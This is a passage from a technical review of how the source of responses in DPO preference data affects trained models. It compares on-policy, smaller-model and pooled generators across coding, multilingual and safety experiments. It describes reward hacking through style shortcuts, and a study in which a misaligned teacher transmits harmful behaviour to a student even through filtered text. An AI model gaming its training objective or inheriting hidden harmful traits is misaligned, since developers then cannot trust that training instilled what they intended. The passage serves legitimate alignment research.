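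Yang and colleagues recognize this starting point and argue that the first update raises the ratio so much that the weight then collapses while the response is still too rare for the model to produce. They are partly right. DPO responds to relative changes in probability, so a pair can lose its influence long before the chosen response becomes likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, a pair's weight drops to 1% once the chosen response's log-ratio exceeds the rejected response's by about 46. Even if that whole lead came from the chosen response becoming more likely, a response that started at $10^{-30}$ would reach only about $10^{-10}$.

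But the argument holds only if the collapse happens almost at once, which depends on the size of the updates and on how the network generalizes. It also assumes that a model must become likely to write a response to learn from it. In six DPO runs with a 14B model, Cai and colleagues found that the log-probability of the chosen responses fell by an average of 7 to 11, depending on the run. Four of those runs still improved the model's programming.

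Yang and colleagues' remedy is to make the chosen responses more likely before DPO begins. The model describes an image, and GPT-4V corrects the errors with as few changes as possible. The researchers then train the model on the corrected descriptions and reference answers with SFT before running DPO. With 4,800 examples, this reduced hallucinations in a 7B model more than the best earlier method did with 16,000. A 13B model also did better with the SFT step than without it. The results fit the theory, but they don't show that DPO alone couldn't learn the corrections, because the model had already been trained on them directly during SFT.

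### Replacing a 9B model's pairs with a 3B model's

In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) tested closeness by changing which model wrote the preference pairs. They translated 20,000 English prompts into six other European languages. EuroLLM-9B wrote 64 responses to each prompt in each language, and a reward model scored them. They used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and, instead of the worst, rejected the response whose score was nearest to two standard deviations below the prompt's average.

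They then repeated the process with responses from aya-3B, a smaller model from another developer, and trained the same 9B model on them. The table shows the average change in the 9B model's benchmark scores across the seven languages, calculated from the published results:

| Training of the 9B model | Its own responses | The 3B model's responses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, one language at a time | +0.7 | +0.1 |
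| DPO, all languages together | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| SFT on the best responses, one language at a time | −0.8 | −4.7 |
| SFT on the best responses, all languages together | 0.0 | −6.8 |

Training the 9B model on the 3B model's pairs instead of its own removed most of the gain from DPO in one setting and about half in the other. But both gains were small, and the larger gain depends on Italian, where the 9B model's own responses raised its score by 3.6 points on only three datasets. Across the other six languages, training on one language at a time gave an average gain of 0.2 points whether the responses came from the 9B or the 3B model.

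SFT was far more sensitive than DPO to which model wrote the responses. SFT on the 3B model's best responses did serious damage, while DPO on pairs from the same model was roughly harmless. This agrees with what Geng and colleagues found for weak generators.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to closeness, not data quality, but their experiment changed both. The 3B model scored 48.4 on the Danish benchmarks and the 9B model scored 65.0, so the 3B model's best responses were probably worse. They also sampled the 3B model's responses at a lower temperature (0.1, compared with 0.7 for the 9B model), which may have narrowed the quality gap within each pair.

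Updating the responses during training didn't help in a test on Danish. When the researchers built the pairs from new responses that the 9B model generated as it trained, its score stayed within 0.2 points of where it started. A fixed set of the model's earlier responses raised the score by about 0.6 points.

### When in training each kind of response helped

The better source can also change as a model improves. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, trained several models for two rounds of DPO. In each round, the responses came either from UltraFeedback's mixed pool of generators or from the model itself. The same judge, a small model called PairRM, labelled both kinds of pair. The scores are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

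| Model and previous training | Score before the round | Gain from UltraFeedback responses | Gain from its own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, no earlier round | 24.6 | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Llama-3 8B, after UltraFeedback | 27.7 | +0.1 | +12.8 |
| Llama-3 8B, after its own responses | 34.0 | +2.3 | +10.5 |
| Zephyr 7B, no earlier round | 8.1 | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Zephyr 7B, after UltraFeedback | 20.8 | +3.0 | +12.5 |
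| Zephyr 7B, after its own responses | 13.7 | +8.5 | +5.5 |
| Phi-2 2.7B, no earlier round | 5.8 | +0.2 | −1.6 |

Llama-3, which had already gone through extensive preference training, always did better with its own responses than with other models' responses. Zephyr, which had only been through SFT, gained more from other models' responses at first and more from its own afterwards. It reached 33.3% when trained in that order, compared with 19.2% after two rounds on its own responses. Phi-2, the weakest of the three, never did better with its own responses.

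Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. A model that has learned little about what people prefer needs varied examples, which a mixed pool supplies. Once it has learned the basics, it benefits more from high-quality responses.

To check whether closeness was responsible, they also trained Zephyr on responses from Llama-3, which are off-policy but of higher quality and less varied than UltraFeedback's. In the first round, the Llama-3 responses added 5.4 points, about the same as Zephyr's own. After a round on UltraFeedback, they added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 from a second round of UltraFeedback. Responses from another good model therefore gave much of the advantage that on-policy responses had in the later round. Zephyr's own responses still led by about four points in length-corrected win rate, but the uncorrected win rates were almost equal, at 36.9% and 37.0%.

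The researchers propose choosing a source by having a judge compare the model's own responses with the off-policy ones and using whichever wins more often. Llama-3's own responses won 62% of these comparisons at the start, and Phi-2's won 23%. Zephyr's won 40% before training and 66% after the UltraFeedback round. The rule failed once, for Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses. The rule mainly measures quality, because it relies on a judge's preferences. In these experiments, a model's own responses usually became the better training data once they were of higher quality than the off-policy ones.

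### Smaller models as sources of rejected responses

In both of these studies, changing the source changed the chosen and rejected responses together. Cai and colleagues changed only the rejected ones.

They built on a recipe from *SODA* (2026), in which a model first learns from a stronger model's answers through SFT. DPO then trains it to prefer those answers to its own, which are collected only once. *SODA* concludes that targeting the model's own errors matters far more than continually collecting new responses.

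Cai and colleagues applied this approach to Qwen2.5 models with 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B parameters. They first trained each model on GPT-4o's solutions to 75,752 programming problems. For DPO, they used 24,248 other problems, again with a GPT-4o solution as the chosen response. They ran every program, and each chosen solution passed its tests while each rejected one failed at least one.

For a trained model of a given size, the problems, chosen solutions, starting point and training settings never changed. The rejected programs came from one of three kinds of source: smaller Qwen2.5 models, the original model of the same size before SFT, or the reference model itself. Only the reference model's programs are strictly on-policy. The score is the average success rate over four attempts at each of 5,000 new problems:

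| Trained model | After SFT | More SFT on the chosen solutions | DPO, smaller models' failures | DPO, original model's failures | DPO, reference model's failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55.6 | 56.3 | 57.4–58.5 | 54.6 | 52.7 |
| 14B | 60.2 | 60.9 | 61.6–62.6 | 59.6 | 58.2 |
| 32B | 62.9 | 64.5 | 64.7–65.5 | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| 72B | 65.2 | 65.0 | 66.7–67.5 | 65.9 | 65.1 |

All 18 combinations with a smaller generator beat both kinds of self-generated failure. For the 7B and 14B models, DPO on their own failures was worse than no DPO. Among the smaller generators, strength made little difference. The 14B model scored 62.5, 62.0, 62.6 and 61.6 with failures from the 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B and 7B models. The small generators also needed much less computation. The researchers estimated that getting failures from the 0.5B model took 0.9% of the computation required with the 72B model.

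The advantage was mainly in reliability. When a problem counted as solved if any of the four attempts succeeded, the differences between sources mostly shrank to about a point or less. On four outside programming benchmarks, failures from the smaller generators usually still gave better results, but the 32B model scored higher with the original model's failures (53.9) than with those of the 0.5B model (52.8) or the 1.5B model (53.5).

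The researchers ran a similar test in mathematics, with correct DeepSeek-R1 solutions as the chosen responses and wrong solutions as the rejected ones. On the MATH-500 benchmark, the 14B model scored 83.2% with a 3B model's wrong solutions and 81.3% with those of the original 14B model. The 72B model, which had less room to improve, scored 91.8% with its own wrong solutions and between 91.5% and 92.7% with those of smaller Qwen models.

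Failures from smaller models in another family, three Llama models with 1B to 8B parameters, also gave better results than self-generated failures in all nine programming comparisons and in eight of nine on MATH-500.

To check that the source was responsible, the researchers mixed failures from Llama 1B and the original 14B model at random:

| Share of failures from Llama 1B | Score of the trained 14B model |
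|---|---|
| 0% | 59.73 |
| 25% | 61.58 |
| 50% | 62.04 |
| 75% | 62.67 |
| 100% | 63.28 |

The score rose at every step, and the first quarter of the replacements produced about half of the total gain. Mixing in failures from Qwen 3B gave a similar rise, from 59.58 to 62.63.

### Reassigned, shuffled and meaningless responses

A wrong program might help because it shows a specific error in solving that problem. Cai and colleagues tested this by gradually removing the connection between the problem and the rejected program. They first paired each failed program with a different problem, renaming its main function to match and checking that it failed the new tests. They then shuffled the pieces of code within each of these programs, which left programming vocabulary but no working logic. Finally, they replaced the programs with artificial gibberish of the same length.

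| Rejected response | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (more SFT on the chosen solutions) | 56.3 | 60.9 | 64.5 | 65.0 |
| Gibberish | 57.4 | 60.9 | 64.5 | 65.2 |
| Shuffled code from another problem | 57.9 | 61.7 | 65.2 | 65.7 |
| Intact code from another problem | 58.6 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 66.4 |
| Code for the same problem | 58.5 | 62.6 | 65.5 | 67.5 |

Using gibberish as the rejected response added almost nothing except for the 7B model, so having just any response to reject was not enough. Code written for the wrong problem gave at least half of the gain over gibberish for the three smaller models, and slightly less than half for the 72B. Even shuffled code helped. A large part of the benefit therefore came from general features of the failed programs rather than from mistakes on a particular problem.

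More surprisingly, the 7B, 14B and 32B models did better with gibberish than with either kind of self-generated failure, even though those failures were relevant, correctly labelled and close to the trained model. Small generators therefore succeeded partly because self-generated failures did harm.

### Why a near miss can be a poor rejected response

Cai and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of DPO, illustrated by the small programming problem of returning the largest number in a list. The correct program is `max(xs)`. One wrong program, `min(xs)`, returns the smallest number. Another, `max(0, max(xs))`, is nearly correct and fails only when every number is negative.

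When DPO prefers the correct program to `min(xs)`, it pushes the model towards choosing the maximum. If the rejected response is the near miss, which also chooses the maximum, the two pushes on that feature cancel, and the pair only discourages the unnecessary zero. If the rejected response is gibberish, nothing cancels the push towards choosing the maximum. A near miss can therefore be worse than gibberish if the model still needs to learn to choose the maximum, but better than both gibberish and `min(xs)` if the unnecessary zero is its main problem.

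The general version represents each response $y$ as a list of features $\phi(x,y)$. Let $\hat{u}$ be the direction in which a small change to the model most improves its performance, and let $\bar{\phi}_0(x)$ be the average features of some comparison set of rejected responses, such as gibberish. Each rejected response then has a transfer score:

$$k(x,y) = \langle \hat{u},\; \bar{\phi}_0(x) - \phi(x,y) \rangle$$

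The score is positive if using this response in place of the comparison set starts training in a better direction. Let $a$ be the average size of the scores, ignoring their signs, and let $c$ be the share of that total that comes from negative scores. The average score is then $a(1-2c)$. If 70% of a generator's responses score +1 and 30% score −1, then $a = 1$, $c = 0.3$ and the average is 0.4. The researchers prove that the gain in performance over the comparison set is at least

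$$K a (1 - 2c) - E$$

$K$ grows in proportion to the total amount of training, while the error term $E$ grows with the square of that amount. A set of rejected responses with a positive average score is therefore sure to help if training is short enough.

The bound explains how a wrong answer can be a poor rejected response, but it doesn't predict which generator will be best. Nobody can observe $a$ and $c$ directly, and they depend on what the trained model still has to learn. The proof also assumes that the features stay fixed throughout training, which is only approximately true of a real network.

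### Likelihood under the reference model

The likelihood of each rejected response under the reference model is a related quantity that can be measured. A near miss from a capable model will often contain the same kind of code that the reference model writes. Across the sources for each trained model, a higher average likelihood went with a lower final score. The correlation ranged from −0.75 for the 32B model to −0.97 for the 7B model, though each figure rests on only five to eight sources.

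For the 14B model, the largest difference was between training with the 7B generator's failures, which gave a score of 61.6, and training with the original 14B model's failures, which gave 59.6. Likelihood can't explain this difference, because the two sets of failures were about equally likely under the reference model, with average log-probabilities per token of −0.221 for the 7B generator's and −0.226 for the original 14B model's.

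A more direct experiment compared failed programs from the same generator. Five generators each wrote eight candidate programs for every problem. From each generator's failures on a problem, the researchers selected one with low likelihood, one with high likelihood and one without regard to likelihood. They kept only problems for which a generator's three selected programs all ran to completion, passed the same fraction of tests and differed in length by at most 32 tokens, which left 20,136 problems.

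For all five generators, training on the low-likelihood failures produced a better model than training on the high-likelihood ones. The difference was largest for the 1.5B generator, at 1.26 points (63.14 compared with 61.88), and between 0.45 and 0.63 points for the others. Because the three selections passed the same share of tests, this is good evidence that likelihood itself matters, although differences of half a point could partly be chance.

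The effect of likelihood is much smaller than the gap between generators. Even the 7B generator's high-likelihood failures gave 61.5, while the 14B generator's low-likelihood failures gave 59.9. The 7B generator's programs were more likely under the reference model than the 14B generator's (−0.18 per token compared with −0.36), so if likelihood were the main cause, the 14B generator's programs should have given the better results.

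### What the experiment means for filters

Replacing the original 14B model's failed programs with the 3B model's raised the trained model's score by about three points. Every rejected program had failed at least one test, so a developer who kept only that result would have treated the two models' failures as interchangeable. The experiment therefore bears directly on the claim that automatic filters overlook something important about generators.

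The result also goes against the usual preference for strong generators, because regenerating the rejected responses with a larger model would have cost more and produced a worse model.

However, a pass-or-fail filter counts a program that fails one test out of ten as wrong, the same as a program that fails all ten. Weaker generators probably produced more of the worst failures, which would widen the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses. The likelihood experiment matched the share of tests passed within each generator but not between generators. A filter that recorded how badly each program failed might therefore capture some of the difference without any information about the generator.

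The length of the failures may also have contributed, at least for the smallest model. The 0.5B generator's failures averaged 467 tokens, compared with 240 to 305 for the other Qwen generators. But the 3B generator's failures, which averaged 292 tokens, gave a much better result than the original 14B model's, which averaged 305.

### Squaring the results with CroCo

The results in *CROCO*, by Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, favour a model's own responses, while those in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, by Cai and colleagues, favour a smaller model's. But *CROCO* took both the chosen and the rejected responses from the weaker generator, whereas *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* always used correct solutions from GPT-4o as the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues found that the chosen response's quality usually matters most, so a weaker generator could easily do harm when it writes the chosen responses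 and help when it writes the rejected ones.

The small gain that Geng and colleagues got by preferring an 8B Llama model's own responses to a 3B model's fits this explanation.

The tasks may matter too. Cai and colleagues trained and tested each model on the same kind of problem, either programming or mathematics. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott trained on general prompts and tested mainly reading comprehension, knowledge and common sense, where a round of DPO had little effect with either source of responses. They also updated only a small set of added parameters, while Cai and colleagues trained the whole model for the programming tests.

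However, subject matter alone probably can't explain why the studies disagree. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) reports that on-policy pairs help most on reasoning tasks with a definite right answer, while off-policy pairs help mostly on more general tasks. If programming and mathematics simply favoured off-policy data, we would expect the reverse. The paper also reports more consistent improvements from mixing the two kinds. Safety may follow yet another pattern, since Wang and colleagues found advantages for pairs that the trained model wrote itself.

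A clearer test would take the chosen and rejected responses from either the model being trained or a smaller one, and train the model on all four combinations. It would match the chosen responses for quality and the rejected ones for how badly they fail. None of these studies did this. The evidence so far gives developers a reason to try a model's own best responses as the chosen ones, but little reason to assume that its own failures make the best rejected ones.

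## Style differences that reveal the generator

When one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, any habit that distinguishes the two models also predicts which response was chosen. A model trained on these pairs can lower the DPO loss by copying the style of the chosen responses, such as bullet points or a stock opening phrase, without learning what makes an answer better. This is a form of reward hacking, which means doing well on a training objective without doing what the developer wanted.

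Language models are easy to tell apart by their writing. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) gave several models the same prompts and trained a classifier to recognize which model had written each response. The classifier stayed accurate when the prompts fixed the length and format of the answers. Shuffling the words in each response barely reduced its accuracy, so word choice alone must reveal a good deal about which model wrote it. But the classifier did only slightly better than chance at telling apart responses that one model wrote under different sampling settings.

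### How well a style feature predicts the label

Curci and colleagues worked out how much a single habit gives away. Suppose that we have to guess which response in a pair is the chosen one, and can see only whether each response has some feature, such as bold headings. If just one response has it, we always guess the same way. If both or neither have it, we toss a coin. For a fixed pair of generators, the best such guess is right with probability

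$$\text{Acc}_f = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

Here $p_c$ is how often the feature appears in responses from the model that writes the chosen ones, and $p_r$ is the same rate for the model that writes the rejected ones.

Suppose the chosen responses come from a larger model that uses headings in 80% of its responses, and the rejected ones from a smaller model that uses them in 30%. Only the chosen response has headings in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of pairs, so guessing that the response with headings was chosen is correct. Only the rejected response has them in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, where the same guess is wrong. The other 38% are ties, and a coin flip is right for half of them. Headings alone would therefore give the right label in 56% + 19% = 75% of pairs, as the formula predicts, even if they did nothing to improve an answer.

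The proof assumes that the two models write independently. Real responses probably violate this, since a prompt that calls for a list tends to get one from both models. But the formula doesn't need the assumption for a single yes-or-no feature. If the larger model used headings on every prompt where the smaller one did, then in 50% of pairs only the chosen response would have them, and the rest would be ties, so the guess would still be right 75% of the time.

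More data doesn't help, because every new prompt comes with the same two authors and the same difference in habits.

### What a mixed pool of generators changes

Drawing the responses from several pairs of models can make a style feature less predictive of which response was chosen. Suppose two pairs each supply half the data. In one, headings are 50 percentage points more common in the chosen responses, and in the other they are 30 points less common. The average gap is (50 − 30)/2 = 10 points, so headings predict the label only 55% of the time.

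This works only if both pairs write about the same subjects. If one pair wrote all the mathematics responses and the other wrote all the code, a model could learn that headings mark the chosen response in mathematics and the rejected one in code. It would be right 75% of the time on mathematics and 65% on code, or 70% overall. Curci and colleagues therefore conclude that generators need to vary within each subject, not just across the dataset.

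Pooling also fails when stronger models share a style. If headings were more common in the chosen responses of both pairs, by 50 and 30 points, they would predict the label 70% of the time, and adding pairs with the same tendency wouldn't lower that figure. Curci and colleagues acknowledge this case and leave it for later work. Their result for mixed pools also assumes that whoever picks the chosen response considers only quality. A judge that favours long answers would make length informative again, however many models wrote them.

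### Single pairs compared with the original data

Curci and colleagues tested the theory on the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. Many models had written the responses in that data, and a language-model judge had ranked the responses. The researchers kept the prompts but replaced all the responses with those of two models from one family, and always labelled the larger model's response as chosen. They did this with five pairs of models from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families.

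The table shows how DPO changed each trained model's average benchmark score, in percentage points. The last column is for a dataset from nine generators with no judge.

| Trained model | Original data | Average of five single pairs | Nine generators, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B (after SFT) | +4.80 | −0.14 | – |
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
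| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

The OLMo average covers four benchmarks, and the other averages cover seven. The contrast is greatest for OLMo 2 1B, the model the developers built the original dataset for, but the other small models also gained much more from the original data. Mistral hardly improved with any of the datasets, and two of the five single pairs improved it slightly more than the original data did. The researchers trained two more models on only one pair, Qwen3 4B over 0.6B. Qwen1.5 7B lost 2.99 points with that pair and gained 1.14 with the original data, while Aya 8B gained 0.76 with the pair and 1.77 with the original data.

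Length was an obvious cue in some pairs. The chosen response was longer in about 82% of the Qwen3 pairs and 87% of the Gemma 2 pairs, compared with 55% in the original data. In the OLMo 2 pairs, it was longer slightly less than half the time, yet those pairs also gave poor results, so length can't fully explain them.

The researchers then looked for subtler cues in answers to GSM8K problems. They recorded 11 features of each answer's format, such as bold text, numbered lists and the marks around the final result, and trained a simple classifier on them to separate chosen from rejected answers. They tested two pairs of generators, one of them an OLMo 2 pair with little difference in length. They measured the classifier's performance by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random chosen answer above a random rejected one, so guessing would score 50%. Using format alone, the classifier scored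 83% on one pair and 100%, a perfect separation, on the other.

This shows that a shortcut was available. To find out whether the trained models used it, Curci and colleagues tracked during training how often each model's log-ratio was higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one. This figure was about 27% higher with single pairs than with the original data, although the benchmark scores were lower. A shortcut would produce this result, but a large difference in real quality would also make the pairs easier to rank, and a 32B model's answers are usually much better than a 0.6B model's. The researchers treat the quality difference as equal in the two datasets, which is doubtful because they had replaced every response.

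A direct test would be to remove the style cues and train again. The researchers considered this impractical because the cues differ by subject and nobody can list them all in advance. Instead, they increased the number of generators. They sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark score, drew each pair of responses from two different tiers, and labelled the higher-tier response as chosen.

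For three of the four models tested, this recovered about 16% to 39% of the difference between single pairs and the original data. Most of the improvement was in following instructions. On IFEval, for example, Qwen1.5 4B gained 9.11 points with the nine generators and lost 0.05 with the average single pair.

The nine-model pool used new generators as well as more of them, so some of the improvement may have come from which generators it used rather than how many. Another dataset gives a fairer comparison because it mixed seven generators from the earlier single pairs. Training on it beat the average single pair by only 0.24 to 0.39 points for three models and did slightly worse for the fourth. One reason may be that recognizing the generator was still enough to predict the label, since three of the seven wrote all the chosen responses and the other four wrote all the rejected ones.

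Curci and colleagues have therefore shown convincingly that their single pairs made poor training data. Their evidence that style was the reason is weaker, because most of the original data's advantage remained even after they added generators, and the judge may account for a good part of it.

### Why single pairs worked for other researchers

These results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who matched two multi-model datasets with responses from just Qwen2.5 3B and 1.5B. Lee and colleagues also improved an 8B reasoning model with a single pair, though they didn't compare it with a varied pool. The two experiments that did make that comparison differ in several ways:

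| | Geng and colleagues | Curci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models | 7B and 8B, after SFT only | One 1B model after SFT only, and six chat models of 1.5B to 8B |
| Data | 264,806 pairs | 128,000 pairs (1,000 steps of 128) |
| Generators | Small Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models | Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 models of 0.6B to 32B |
| Longer side | Rejected | Chosen for Qwen3 and Gemma 2, neither for OLMo 2 |
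| Responses cut off at the length limit | Probably included | Discarded |

The last two rows suggest one explanation. Geng and colleagues suspect that the long rejected responses in their data were mostly repetition. If so, learning to avoid them was a harmless shortcut. Curci and colleagues discarded responses that hit the limit. The easiest thing to learn from their Qwen3 and Gemma 2 pairs was to write more, which doesn't make an answer correct. But this can't explain the poor results with OLMo 2 pairs.

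The trained models' starting points may also matter, because a model that has only been through SFT has more to gain from preference data than a finished chat model. But the chat models did improve with the original data, and OLMo 2 1B gained nothing from single pairs even though it had only been through SFT. The trained models' size probably isn't the reason either, because single pairs also gave worse results than the original data when Curci and colleagues trained 7B and 8B models.

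The learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the model, is another possible explanation. Curci and colleagues found that a rate of $10^{-6}$ often did serious damage with single pairs, and that $10^{-7}$ was frequently the best. They extended their search to lower rates to make the comparison fair. At rates that low, a model may barely change in 1,000 steps, which would explain why so many of the single-pair results are close to zero. Needing such low rates is a disadvantage of the data, but it doesn't prove that the models were learning style.

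Some pairs may be worse than others. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) tested seven pairs of generators, with both models in each pair from the same family. In one pair, a 7B model trained to search for information wrote the chosen responses and its 3B sibling wrote the rejected ones. Training on their responses lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a benchmark of multi-step questions. In all the search pairs, the larger model had given the exact correct answer more often, by about 14 to 16 percentage points, so a reliable gap between generators was not enough to ensure improvement. Luck in choosing a pair can't explain everything, though, because 19 of the 21 Qwen2.5 pairs that Geng and colleagues tried improved their model.

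No one has trained the same model on the same prompts with both teams' generators. Until then, the most reasonable reading is that style shortcuts are a real drawback of single pairs, and that their severity varies with the pair and the trained model.

### Safety training with a model's own responses

In *More is Less*, Wang and colleagues tested whether the source of the responses affects safety differently from general ability. They started with six base models with 7B or 8B parameters, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and ran SFT on each with 50,000 general examples and 50,000 safety examples. They then built preference data from seven sources, using the same 10,000 prompts for each, and trained the models on each version with DPO.

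With general prompts from UltraFeedback, a model's average score on five benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and truthfulness differed by at most two percentage points depending on the source of the responses. Scores on individual benchmarks varied more. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, one Mistral model scored 37% on the knowledge test MMLU, down from 47% with the original data, and 50% on TruthfulQA, up from 39%. The two changes cancelled out in the average.

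With safety prompts from a dataset called SafeRLHF, the differences were large. The researchers gave each trained model 100 harmful requests from the benchmark AdvBench, and GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of each answer from one to five. Only a rating of five counted as a failure. A second measure counted every answer that lacked a standard refusal phrase. The figures here are averages over the six models, calculated from the published results, and lower is safer:

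| Chosen and rejected responses | Who or what set the label | Rated 5 by GPT-4o (%) | No refusal phrase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the trained model | Reward model | 14 | 54 |
| Both from a pool of 11 models | Reward model | 22 | 36 |
| Both from the original dataset | People | 26 | 74 |
| Both from a pool of the six small models | Reward model | 28 | 63 |
| GPT-4o's over the trained model's | Author | 54 | 77 |
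| A larger open model's over the trained model's | Author | 55 | 85 |
| The dataset's preferred response over the trained model's | Author | 57 | 86 |

GPT-4o rated the models trained only on their own responses as the safest, and those trained to prefer another model's responses over their own as the least safe. The pattern held when the researchers repeated the experiment with 10,000 prompts from HH-RLHF.

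When another model wrote the chosen responses, its strength made little difference. Chosen responses taken from the existing dataset, which came from Alpaca models of several sizes, did about as badly as GPT-4o's. In all three of the worst sources, the trained model wrote every rejected response and none of the chosen ones.

Style may not be the only problem with that arrangement, because no one checked whether the chosen response was the safer one. All six models already had some safety training, so they must sometimes have refused harmful requests. If a refusal was paired with a less cautious chosen response, the pair taught the model to prefer that response over the refusal. The original dataset supports this explanation. Its responses also came from other models, but people had compared them for safety, and the failure rate after training on it was only 26%. The published results don't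 include the models' failure rates before DPO, so we can't tell whether the three worst sources made the models less safe or just failed to make them safer.

The most important comparison for automatic filters is between the trained model's own responses and the two pools. In all three cases, the same reward model picked the best and worst responses to the same prompts. Only the models that wrote the responses changed, yet the failure rate ranged from 14% to 28%. This is some of the best evidence that a score can fail to reflect something about where a response came from. It isn't conclusive, because a pool of 11 models probably also produced wider quality gaps than a single model did.

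Which of these sources was best depends on the safety measure. When safety was measured by counting refusal phrases, the models trained on the 11-model pool did at least as well as the self-trained ones in all six cases. This measure is crude because it counts a refusal in unusual words as a failure. GPT-4o's ratings are probably a better guide to harm, and the average rating was better with self-training for all six models, although by less than 0.1 on the five-point scale for two of them. For three of the models, the failure rates differed by only two or three requests out of 100.

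The test has other limits. An answer that GPT-4o rated four out of five counted as safe. All the requests came from one benchmark. A model that refused every request would have scored perfectly, and Wang and colleagues measured general ability on models trained with the UltraFeedback prompts instead of the safety prompts, so their results don't show whether the safest models also refused harmless requests.

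The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two kinds of chosen response for safety prompts: refusals written by people, and refusals the model itself produced when given extra instructions in its system prompt. The developers adopted the model's own refusals, though the report gives no figures for the comparison.

### How easily a classifier can separate the two sides

Wang and colleagues suspected a style shortcut because the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps when GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses and the model being trained wrote the rejected ones. When the model being trained wrote both, the loss fell slowly and stayed fairly high.

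A linear classifier, which adds up weighted features of a response, was trained to predict whether a response was chosen or rejected. When GPT-4o wrote one of the two groups, the classifier separated them almost completely. For self-generated pairs, its scores for chosen and rejected responses overlapped.

Across all the models and data sources, the safest results came from pairs that were moderately hard to separate. The researchers think the models learned superficial differences when the pairs were very easy to separate. Pairs that were very hard to separate may have differed too little in safety to teach anything. This pattern is a correlation, and the sources also differed in other ways. A developer could still use it to filter data with little compute, by training a classifier to measure separability before running DPO.

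The researchers couldn't identify the superficial differences. In the data where the dataset's preferred responses replaced the chosen side, they controlled for three possible cues, one at a time. The model's failure rate was 51% before any of these changes, 49% after they matched the average lengths, 60% after they removed stray formatting, and 53% after they kept only pairs whose responses were equally relevant to the prompt. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* showed that a model can be identified even from shuffled words, so it isn't surprising that removing one cue at a time left enough others for a model to use.

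Curci and colleagues recommend more generators, while Wang and colleagues got their safest models with only one. Both can be right because, under the formula for style features, a feature predicts the label only if its frequency differs between chosen and rejected responses. If a single model writes both responses, its style features appear equally often in each, except for any that affect the judge's choice. If many models write both chosen and rejected responses, their style differences tend to average out. The difference in frequency is greatest when one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones.

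### Filtered text and a misaligned teacher

The source of a training signal can matter even when a filter has removed every visibly bad response. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with models that had learned to give harmful answers. The work concerns a model's traits, not its strength. Each experiment started with two copies of the same model. The researchers fine-tuned one copy, called the teacher, on harmful answers in a narrow area such as medical advice. The other copy, the trained model, began with its normal safe behaviour.

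In the main test, the teacher wrote nothing. The trained model answered 240 harmless prompts itself, and training adjusted it according to how probable the teacher found each token of its answers. The loss, called on-policy distillation, is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_i \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_T(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}\Big]$$

Here $y_i$ is a token in the trained model's answer, $y_{<i}$ is the text before it, and $\pi_T$ is the teacher's probability. If the trained model gave a word a probability of 20%, training tends to make that word more likely when the teacher gives it 40% and less likely when the teacher gives it 5%. Unlike the SFT and DPO losses, this one includes the teacher's probabilities, so the teacher can influence training through more than the text.

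To see whether the trained model was just repeating its own occasional bad answers, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate each answer for safety and coherence before it could affect training. The filter discarded 15% to 20% of them. The table shows how often each model then gave harmful but coherent answers:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 14B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned teacher | 52.1% | 49.8% | 46.5% |
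| Trained on its own answers, unfiltered | 39.3% | 36.8% | 34.4% |
| Trained on its own answers, filtered | 39.6% | 37.6% | 33.8% |
| SFT on the teacher's filtered answers | 29.8% | 27.1% | 26.3% |

Filtering the answers made no real difference. In related experiments, the researchers kept the teacher the same and changed which model wrote the text. With a misaligned Qwen3 teacher that supplied its full next-token probabilities, the rate of harmful answers was 62.4% when Qwen3 wrote the text and 58.9% when Llama did. With a safe teacher, even harmful text did little damage. A misaligned Llama model's rate of harmful answers fell from 75.3% to 3.3% after a safe teacher guided it on the same kind of data that had misaligned it.

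These results don't show that filters fail because they overlook generator strength. The teacher had the same size and origin as the trained model, and it guided training directly, which a generator in an ordinary preference dataset can't do.

The last row of the table is closer to ordinary practice because its model learned only from filtered text. The harmful behaviour still spread, though less strongly. Some mildly bad advice may have passed the filter, which accepted any answer that scored above 60 out of 100 for safety. The shared starting point may also have made the trait easier to pass on, whereas most alignment data comes from models that are not near-copies of the one being trained.

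## Filtering and rewriting matched to the trained model

The same response can improve one model and harm another, so some researchers use the trained model to help filter or rewrite responses. They usually rely on the probabilities that the model assigns to responses, which take little compute to calculate and indicate how unfamiliar a text is to the model. Other methods build responses partly from text that the trained model generated.

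### Predicting which generator will suit a model

Xu and colleagues wanted to rank generators for a given base model without fine-tuning it on each one's answers. They blamed the Larger Models' Paradox on answers that suit small models badly. Their score, the Compatibility-Adjusted Reward (CAR), therefore marks a generator down when the base model finds its answers improbable:

$$\text{CAR} = \frac{r}{1 + \beta L}$$

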